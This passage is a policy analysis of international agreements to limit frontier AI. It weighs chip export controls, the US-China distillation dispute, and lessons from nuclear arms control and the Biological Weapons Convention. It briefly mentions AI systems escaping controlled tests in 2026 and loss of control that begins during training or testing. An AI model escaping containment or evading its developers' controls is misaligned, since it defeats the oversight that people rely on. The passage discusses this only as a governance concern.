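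An inexact limit can still be useful. Drivers know what a speed limit requires and police can check whether they comply, even though it does not perfectly separate safe driving from dangerous driving. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped battleships at 35,000 tons, although a ship's tonnage is only a rough guide to its fighting power.

Governments already set rough limits on AI when they want to. American officials did not need a general theory of dangerous AI to write a chip rule of November 2026, which covers data centres that supply "significant volumes" of computing power to Chinese companies but exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. It is harder to keep limits up to date as developers learn to do more with less computing power, so an agreement would need a procedure for changing its limits.

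### Companies lead, and their money is committed

Private companies build most frontier models, so governments would be negotiating over a technology they mostly do not own and may not fully understand. The companies could also lose a lot of money if development were limited. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent around $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres. Advanced chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, so investors would notice the losses from even a short pause.

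Commercial pressure can also weaken safety work inside a company. In 2024 several prominent researchers left OpenAI's safety groups, including its team for controlling superintelligence, over concerns that release schedules were taking precedence over safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* treats the departures as evidence that developers were trading safety for speed.

Companies also lobby on international questions. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, as saying in November 2026 that the chipmaker Nvidia and Jensen Huang were "key drivers" of the argument for selling chips to China. Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier and returned later that month.

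But not all companies want an unlimited race. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. A developer that would like to slow down but fears falling behind has a commercial reason to support a rule that binds its competitors too. DuPont, the largest producer of the CFCs that damage the ozone layer, set a precedent in 1986 when it supported international limits, a year before governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. DuPont could expect to sell substitutes, which made the decision easier. AI companies could similarly keep selling access to existing models under a cap on more powerful ones, so their data centres would not become worthless.

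Governments can overrule companies when they consider the stakes high enough. For years, the US government has restricted Nvidia's chip sales to China, one of the company's largest potential markets, despite Nvidia's objections.

### Chip controls and what they do to trust

US export restrictions on advanced chips are now among the main sources of distrust between the United States and China. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes the early rules. The Commerce Department's export control office set out the later ones in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), its May 2026 guidance and *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

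| Date | American measure |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for exports of certain advanced chips to China |
| October 2023 | Wider controls to close loopholes |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip exports worldwide; never enforced |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review, in place of a presumption of refusal, for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and weaker chips |
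| May 2026 | Confirmation that Chinese-headquartered companies' purchases of advanced chips need licences even outside China |
| November 2026 | Controls on remote access by Chinese companies, licences for five more countries, and formal repeal of the Diffusion Rule |

Under the earlier rules, a Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could still rent them in Malaysia or Thailand and train a model there over the internet. The November rule addresses this gap. Data centres that already supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies now have 90 days to obtain an American licence, or they may lose access to future exports.

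The administration announced the rule on November 16, three days before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. According to the Commerce Department's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. Trump described the disagreement among American officials as a choice between being "friendly with China" and having "a blowup", and called both positions acceptable. The rule's timing, Trump's remarks and the looser policy on the H200 in January give Beijing little idea of what American policy will be in a year.

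China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against understandings between the two sides (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but asked Washington to return to talks (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

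Supporters of the controls can reply that a larger American lead would leave more time for caution. The model of Armstrong and colleagues partly supports them, because the leader's safety level rises with its lead, but that level also falls as enmity rises. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If chip controls raise the lead to 0.5 but also raise enmity to 1, the safety level stays at 0.5. Nobody knows how large the two effects are in reality.

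### The dispute over distillation

The United States also accuses Chinese developers of using distillation to copy American models. OpenAI and Anthropic complained about this early in 2026, and the White House did so in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The advisory lists which American models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies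 warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

China's foreign ministry dismissed the claims as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique, said some American companies had distilled Chinese models, and accused Washington of "double standards" (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*).

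There is good evidence that Chinese developers distil American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. Chinese government documents encourage distillation but do not tell companies to copy American models.

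It is much less certain how far distillation explains China's progress. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. The Reuters documents show that the practice is widespread, but not how much it has contributed.

The United States and China discussed the issue in Chengdu in July. Chinese officials said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. In October the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and Beijing objected again (China Economic Net, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

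The dispute makes an agreement harder. If China could keep improving its models by copying American ones, a limit on large training runs might restrain the United States more than China. But copying also makes racing less attractive for the leader, because an advantage that others can copy is worth less. If copying reduced the value of winning alone from 10 to 7 in the two-state game, racing against a restrained rival would be worthwhile only if the risk of catastrophe was below about 4%.

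Distrust need not prevent an agreement. States have managed arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks. Coe and Vaynman add that good enough monitoring removes the need for trust, because each side can detect cheating and respond. China's commerce ministry replied angrily to the distillation advisory but still said it was willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" on AI, and the US–China dialogue went ahead.

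### Sovereignty and the fear of being locked out

Many countries worry instead that limits on AI would preserve the advantage of those already ahead. A cap on new frontier models would leave American companies with the best existing ones. A country hoping to catch up might see the cap as protecting those companies' market, whatever its safety benefits.

The November chip rule gives some grounds for this worry. Exporters now need American licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the US government considers these countries likely routes to China. American companies' data centres there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, so local competitors may face delays that American companies avoid. The Commerce Department also says it will consider import restrictions and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion.

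China's commerce ministry says the United States wants a monopoly in computing power and data, and wants to keep other countries from sharing in the benefits of AI. China has an interest in saying so, since Chinese companies gain most if US restrictions fail. But governments that distrust China's motives may still share the complaint.

Sovereignty is a related objection. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, and Russia wants its models to run in Russian-owned data centres. Any government may hesitate to let foreigners decide which research its scientists can do. However, refusing an agreement does not protect a country from an AI system built elsewhere. A third country with no frontier developer cannot win the payoff of 10 in the two-state game, but the catastrophe could harm it as much as the racers. Such a country has a strong interest in limits, provided they come with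 access to safe and useful AI.

The leading countries could answer the fairness objection by offering others computing power, medical and educational tools, and a say in how the limits change. Without such an offer, countries outside the race would have to accept its risks now and trust the leaders to share its benefits later.

### President Trump's change of tone

Governments' views of their own interests can change quickly. On September 14, 2026, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press report *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Fifteen days later he signed the accord with technology companies, and in early October he announced the task force that now oversees its deadlines. By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).

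Even after his tone softened, Trump wanted guardrails only if they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). His tone had softened within two months and could harden again.

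The condition about China is still useful to negotiators, because a leader who worries mainly about falling behind might accept guardrails if China did too. A leader who believed AI was harmless would have no reason to accept any. None of these statements proposed a limit that would bind both countries.

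## What does nuclear arms control show about limiting AI?

Nuclear arms control shows that hostile states can agree to limit a dangerous technology. They usually began by limiting what each side could observe from outside, and they took decades to accept close inspection. Nuclear limits depend on a scarce material that inspectors can weigh. Advanced chips are only a partial equivalent for AI, since one chip can help train many models and anyone who has a finished model can copy it.

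### The Baruch Plan of 1946

On June 14, 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the new UN Atomic Energy Commission with a plan under which the United States would eventually give up its atomic bombs. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," he told the delegates (Williams, 2005).

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the plan to a report that consultants to the State Department, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had finished in March. The consultants thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every potentially dangerous nuclear facility itself. The authority would spread these facilities across countries so that no state would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed.

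Baruch kept the authority but changed the terms. Under his plan, private companies would keep mining and refining uranium. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation, and the punishment could include atomic attack. The process would start with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would hand over its bombs only at the end.

Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which states would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect. The veto would stay, and each country would punish violators under its own laws. In December Baruch's plan received ten votes, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

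Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, had already pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, which were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium reserves. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue negotiating. A survey could also have helped American bombers find their targets, and several American generals favoured a preventive war. Even a fairer plan might have failed, because Stalin had been fully committed to building a Soviet bomb since August 1945.

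An agreement between the United States and China that began with an inventory of advanced chips could run into the same problem. China would have to reveal chips that its companies had obtained despite American export controls, and the United States could use the list to tighten those controls. The two countries could instead disclose information simultaneously, in stages, but they would have to agree on which disclosures were of equal value.

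Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan failed for so many reasons that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. They still find it remarkable that influential people in a country with a monopoly on the bomb seriously considered giving it up. Proposals that normally seem naive can become official policy when a new technology frightens people enough, though the support may not last. Baruch's team, for example, backed international control only as long as it required no large compromise from the United States.

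Many American officials also saw little urgency because they overestimated their lead. One war plan assumed that the United States would probably keep its monopoly until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. A government confident of its lead in AI has a similar reason to postpone an agreement and could be just as wrong. Zaidi and Dafoe warn, however, that this history is a single case, so its outcome alone proves little.

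### The test bans

The first major success came in August 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They left out underground tests because seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections to settle doubtful cases. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, while the Soviet Union offered two or three. An explosion in the air, by contrast, released radioactive debris that aircraft could collect far outside the country responsible.

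The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty responded to public fears about fallout, but *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* (Woolf, 2026) finds that it did little to slow the growth of arsenals. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain moved their tests underground. A limit on AI that covered only large data centres, which satellites can see, might similarly push developers towards smaller sites and better algorithms.

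The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is a closer parallel to limits on training compute than more famous arms control treaties are. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. They then disagreed for years about how to measure an explosion from its seismic waves. The rock under the main Soviet test site carried these waves better than the rock in Nevada, so formulas based on American tests overestimated the size of Soviet explosions, and Washington accused Moscow of likely violations. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's site. The treaty took effect in December 1990, 16 years after it was signed. Rivals that set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for AI training would also need a way of measuring compute that both accepted.

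A 1996 treaty would ban all nuclear tests, but it is not in force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. Its members have built about 300 monitoring stations anyway, and these detected all six of North Korea's announced tests.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Every other member promised never to acquire any, and in return gained the right to use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out of the treaty and built bombs. Still, there are nine nuclear powers today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 there might be by the 1970s. American promises to defend allies account for some of the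 difference.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its system of accounting and inspection is known as safeguards. A state reports how much material each plant holds, and inspectors compare the reports with their own measurements using a simple equation:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

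Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. It should then have 110 kg. If inspectors find 108 kg, either someone has taken 2 kg or the measurements are slightly off.

The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, to decide how much missing material matters. It also sets a goal for how quickly inspectors should notice that such an amount is missing.

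| Material | Significant quantity | Time within which inspectors aim to detect a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Accounting works less well at large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals, cameras and unannounced visits.

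South Africa is the clearest success. It secretly built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Inspectors compared years of production records with the uranium that remained and found no sign that the government had kept any back. Their task was unusually easy in one respect, because the government had already decided to disarm and wanted the world to believe that it had.

Iraq was a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty throughout the 1980s while it secretly worked on making bomb material. IAEA inspectors visited regularly, but they checked only what Iraq had declared. They discovered the scale of the programme after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them much wider access. In 1997 the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples. The protocol is voluntary,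 and more than 140 states have accepted it. Inspectors who checked only declared data centres could miss a secret AI project in the same way.

In North Korea, the inspectors did detect a problem when samples they took in 1992 showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. North Korea refused to let them visit two suspicious sites. It later froze its plutonium production under a 1994 deal with the United States, but the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the treaty and, in October 2006, tested a bomb. Accurate monitoring was of limited use because no government was willing to accept the consequences of stopping North Korea by force. An AI agreement would need its members to decide in advance how they would respond to a breakout, especially if it allowed them to leave at short notice.

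### Learning to count weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union spent decades working out how to count each other's weapons.

| Agreement | What the two sides limited | How they checked |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers | Their own satellites and other intelligence |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, all of which they destroyed | On-site inspections |
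| START I, 1991 | Launchers, and warheads estimated by type of missile | Exchanges of data and many kinds of on-site inspection |
| New START, 2010 | Launchers and the warheads actually on each missile | Exchanges of data and up to 18 inspections a year |

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers because satellites could photograph silos and submarines but could not show how many warheads a missile carried. Both countries then put more warheads on their missiles while staying within the limit. Limits on training compute could have a similar weakness, since developers can improve a model after training without adding to its training compute.

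START I dealt with hidden warheads by assigning a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, so every Soviet SS-18 counted as ten even if it carried fewer. Under New START, inspectors could choose a missile and count the objects on top of it. The host country covered the warheads first, so inspectors learned how many there were but not how they were designed. This was a practical way to handle the trade-off between transparency and security that makes arms control so rare.

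The INF Treaty also allowed each side to station inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants. The American plant, in Magna, Utah, belonged to a private company, Hercules. Soviet and later Russian inspectors monitored it for 13 years.

*New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) credits the successive treaties with dramatic cuts in both countries' stockpiles. Woolf points out that the large reductions coincided with better relations between Washington and Moscow, when both governments decided they needed fewer weapons. The treaties probably made the cuts larger and safer, but they did not end the rivalry by themselves.

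### What remains after New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. RANE's *Implications of the Last Major U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Agreement's Expiration* (2026) notes that inspections stopped years before the treaty ended on February 5, 2026. They paused during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023.

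In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments did not reach an agreement. On the day the treaty expired, President Trump called for experts to work on a new one instead, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). American officials want China to join any replacement, and Russia says Britain and France should then join too.

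No binding limit on the size of the American and Russian arsenals remains, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1963 test ban are still in force. To monitor Russian forces, the United States now depends mainly on satellites and other national technical means, which *After New START* (2026) describes as less reliable than inspections on the ground. In late September, DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* that neither country appeared to have deployed extra warheads or launchers. Restraint can therefore outlast a treaty for a while, although each side will find it harder to be sure that the other is still holding back.

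### The three-power declaration of November 2026

The White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) is the American version of a short statement that Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin issued in Shenzhen on November 19. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

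They gave no date for the dialogue and did not commit to limiting or reducing their arsenals. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. China still rejects three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. It has more than 600 warheads, and Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* reports that it could have over 1,000 by 2035.

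The statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" has an uneven record. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on it in 1985 and signed the INF Treaty two years later. The five permanent members of the Security Council repeated it on January 3, 2022, but Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later, as Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*. Woolf had recommended in July 2026 that the nuclear powers reissue such statements as a first step towards managing their competition. By that standard, the declaration by Trump, Xi and Putin is a reasonable first step, but the dialogue will show whether the three governments want to go further.

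China's objection that it is too small to be included would be weaker in AI. It trails the United States in computing power, but its best models are only months behind.

### Where AI resembles nuclear technology

The most encouraging similarity between nuclear weapons and advanced AI is that power is concentrated in a few countries. Three governments were enough to negotiate the 1963 test ban. Klyman and Piliero (2024), who criticize the analogy in *AI and the A-bomb* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*), accept that the United States and China have most of the world's computing power and could decide which controls to place on advanced AI.

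Klyman and Piliero also accept that both technologies depend on a scarce physical input. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and a frontier model needs large numbers of advanced chips. Few countries can produce either. But a bomb uses up its uranium, while a developer can use the same chips to train many models. Chips also have many more harmless uses than bomb-grade uranium, so inspectors could not treat every large purchase as suspicious.

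The shared danger is less obvious with AI than with nuclear weapons. The bombings of August 1945 had shown that atomic bombs worked, and American and Soviet leaders both knew that a nuclear war could destroy their countries. Losing control of a powerful AI system might also harm a government's own people, but experts still disagree about how likely that is.

### Where the comparison fails

Physics fixes the amount of uranium needed for a bomb within fairly narrow limits, so the IAEA can use the same figure, 25 kg, for decades. No such figure exists for AI. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given capability every year, an agreement with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations could, after five years, permit models that would take 3.2 × 10²⁷ operations to train today, 32 times the threshold.

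Another serious difference is that a thief who steals a model's weights can copy them almost for free, which is impossible with a stolen bomb. Moving reactors, fuel and centrifuges across borders also tends to attract attention. A thief would still need many chips to run a stolen model on a large scale, so controlling chips remains useful after training, but much less so for small, efficient models.

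AI is also central to commerce. Klyman and Piliero argue that a clear line separates peaceful nuclear technology from weapons, and that AI has no equivalent. The nuclear line is less clear than they suggest, since the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, and France separates plutonium to make reactor fuel. Still, an electricity company can run an ordinary nuclear power station without bomb-grade uranium, whereas the model that an agreement would forbid may be an AI company's most profitable product.

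Governments controlled and paid for early nuclear work, while companies lead in AI. Klyman and Piliero cite a count in which companies produced 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments produced two. But a government can open a private plant to inspectors from a rival country if it wants to, as the United States did for Soviet inspectors in Utah.

Perhaps the hardest difference to overcome, which Zaidi and Dafoe raise, is that AI has no obvious point beyond which more capability stops being useful. Once a country can retaliate after any nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security, so it can accept a limit on their number. A government that could accept parity in warheads might still fear parity in AI, because a small improvement could lead to a large advantage.

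Finally, AI has not caused a disaster like Hiroshima. The escapes from controlled tests in the summer of 2026 injured nobody and did not frighten the public as images of destroyed cities did. An agreement may not require a catastrophe, however. The test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when leaders came close to nuclear war and then pulled back. A near miss with AI might also change minds, but only if people understood how close it had come to disaster.

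### Norms, experts and accidents

Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, draws three lessons from nuclear weapons. The most hopeful is that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once states build them into institutions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty helped make it normal for states not to have nuclear weapons, so a government that wants a bomb now has to hide its work or justify it. No comparable norm discourages a country from building the most capable AI it can, and most governments regard doing so as a national achievement.

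Maas also finds that organised communities of experts can help bring about arms control. From 1957, the Pugwash conferences let American and Soviet scientists discuss test bans and missile defences when official contacts were poor. The UN's scientific panel on AI could help in a similar way. But scientists campaigned hard for international control of atomic energy in 1946 and lost, so expertise is unlikely to be enough when leaders do not want a deal.

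The third lesson concerns "normal accidents", in which small faults in a complex system combine in unexpected ways. In November 1979, for example, a training scenario got into the live warning system at the American air defence command and looked like a Soviet missile attack. Officers checked other sensors and realised the mistake within minutes. Maas concludes that many military uses of AI will remain prone to such accidents, and that assurances of "meaningful human control" are therefore largely inadequate. This is another reason not to expect too much from the understanding that Trump and Xi reportedly reached on human involvement in military decisions.

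### Limiting what states do with AI

Klyman and Piliero think governments should mainly regulate behaviour, because they cannot stop AI from spreading. They point to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies kept their ships but agreed to avoid dangerous manoeuvres and to warn each other of some actions in advance. The United States and China have since agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and they could also notify each other of large training runs. Klyman and Piliero also note that Americans shared the technology of coded locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union, because both sides were safer if neither could launch by accident. Methods for controlling AI might be worth sharing for the same reason.

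Rules on behaviour remain relevant as the technology changes, but they can be hard to enforce. Klyman and Piliero cite a 2015 promise by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal companies' secrets through hacking. Within a few years, American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

Such rules also work better against some dangers than others. A government can promise not to use AI for propaganda or cyberattacks because it controls those decisions. But loss of control might begin during training or internal testing, before anyone has decided to use the model. Preventing it would require limits on development, or at least on how developers test and contain their models, so agreements on behaviour would not be enough on their own.

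### Building the monitoring first

Rivals can agree to limit weapons even in tense periods. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I while backing opposite sides in the Vietnam War. To agree, they needed a shared fear and a limit that each could check, but the limit did not have to cover the whole problem.

The slow pace of these agreements is more worrying. Fifteen years passed between SALT I, which relied on satellites, and the first treaty with extensive on-site inspections of missiles. AI could change beyond recognition in much less time. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) distinguishes how much states want a limit from how feasible it is. After an accident, states could suddenly want to limit AI, but the means of checking compliance would still take years to build.

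Work on monitoring can begin before a treaty is agreed. In 1986, while official talks on testing were stalled, American scientists working with a private environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site. Their measurements helped show that outsiders could monitor tests there, and two years later the two governments carried out their own joint experiment. The United States and China could start similarly by testing monitoring equipment at one civilian data centre in each country. They would not have to accept a limit on AI first, and they would learn which limits they could check.

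## What does the ban on biological weapons show about limiting AI?

The ban on biological weapons shows that almost every government can agree to give up the military uses of a dangerous technology, but that a powerful state can break its promise for years before anyone proves it. Biology is harder to inspect than nuclear material because the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon, and thousands of companies and universities run such laboratories. Much of AI is hard to inspect for similar reasons, but training a frontier model still takes a large data centre, which is hard to hide.

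### A ban defined by purpose

States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and it took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. They also promise not to make weapons or equipment designed to deliver them.

The convention restricts work on germs according to its purpose and has no list of forbidden germs. A laboratory may keep a small amount of anthrax to test a vaccine, but a government that produces it by the ton or loads it into bombs breaks the treaty. The purpose rule also covers inventions that nobody foresaw in 1972, such as viruses designed with AI. A narrower ban can leave loopholes. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* points out that European powers outlawed poison gas in 1899 only when it came from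 projectiles, so Germany's release of chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915 was technically allowed.

A rule that restricts AI by purpose would not go out of date the way a compute threshold does. But it would be harder to verify than a limit on plutonium, because inspectors can weigh plutonium but have to infer a purpose. It would also fail to cover loss of control over an AI system, because no developer intends that.

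The convention has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Members are supposed to exchange information every year about their laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but many do not. In a paper for the convention's current working group, the United States notes that these exchanges "do not constitute verification".

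### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then expanded its secret weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made vaccines and medicines. Biopreparat and the military laboratories eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Some of them assumed that the United States was cheating too, and there were no inspections that could have shown they were wrong.

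In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but some prominent American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and no outsider could examine the site.

The truth came out slowly. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In May 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. It published its results in November 1994, fifteen years after the deaths.

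*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the convention relied too heavily on what states reported about themselves. After Yeltsin's admission, Russia agreed in 1992 to let American and British experts visit its laboratories, but it never opened the main military ones, and the arrangement broke down within a few years. The US State Department still says Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

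The Soviet case suggests that an AI agreement should protect and reward insiders who report violations, since defectors exposed violations that official exchanges had not revealed. But the defector Vladimir Pasechnik came forward about 15 years after Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organization, began its work, and a secret AI project might take only months.

### The attempt to add inspections

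In 1991 the convention's members asked government experts to study whether anyone could verify compliance. They identified measures that could help, and a special conference accepted their conclusion in 1994, according to the Arms Control Association. Negotiations on a binding protocol began the next year. By 2001 the chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed passages into a 218-page compromise. It would have required states to declare certain laboratories, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations.

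On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator Donald Mahley told the other delegations that the United States would not support the draft protocol, even with changes. The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives two main reasons.

The Bush administration doubted that inspectors would find anything. It estimated that the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and that their number and locations kept changing. States could declare only some of these facilities, and inspectors could visit only some of the declared ones. Most visits would also take place in countries with large biotechnology industries, and Mahley considered those countries the least likely to cheat. The administration concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce reliable information.

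The other reason was the risk to secrets. A factory's layout can show a competitor how it achieves its output, and its capacity can reveal the size of its market. The United States also had the largest declared programme for defending against biological weapons, so it had the most military information to lose. Mahley added that a rival could falsely accuse a company, which could then refute the charge only by revealing more information.

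Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the US rejection a huge mistake. They pointed out that over 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks had just backed the chairman's text as the basis for a final decision, and that some of the American objections did not match its contents. They mainly argued that inspections would combine with export controls, defences against disease and the threat of punishment to form a "web of deterrence" that made a weapons programme seem not worth the trouble, so inspections did not have to deter cheating by themselves.

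Inspectors who miss a secret programme one year could still expose it later, because a cheat has to avoid discovery every year. If inspections had an independent 10% chance of exposing the programme each year, the chance of exposing it within ten years would be about 65%. This argument is weaker if inspectors mostly visit innocent laboratories, since the yearly chance could then be close to zero. Neither side could show what the real yearly chance was.

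*A Turning Point to Nowhere?* (Rissanen, 2001) reports that the talks ended without a protocol in the early hours of August 18. The United States was not the only obstacle, since at least one other delegation wanted separate export controls dissolved once a protocol took effect, a demand Washington would never have accepted.

### Where the talks stand in late 2026

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group in 2022, which put verification back on their formal agenda for the first time in 20 years, according to UNIDIR's *Verifying the BWC*. The group works by consensus and is due to hold its last session from December 7 to 11, 2026. By the end of August, its members had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text of their final report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That agreement is provisional,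 because a state can withdraw its consent to any passage if the whole report fails.

A successful report would recommend a scientific advisory body, a system for international assistance and another working group to continue discussing verification. It would still not create an inspectorate. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes disagreement, including questions from the United States, over whether any future arrangements could be legally binding. Those questions are in some tension with President Trump's promise to the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using AI for verification.

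Export controls are another obstacle. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains that some states want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful purposes, while others insist on their right to refuse dangerous exports. Iran and Russia have objected most in recent sessions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said in August that an agreement was still possible but that the process "risks imploding" without one.

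A treaty on AI could stall in the same way if governments signed a ban first and left verification for later, especially if every member had to approve the verification rules. The negotiators of 1972 may have had no better option, because the Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors on its territory. Still, because of their ban, no government openly admits to having biological weapons.

### How chemical weapons differ

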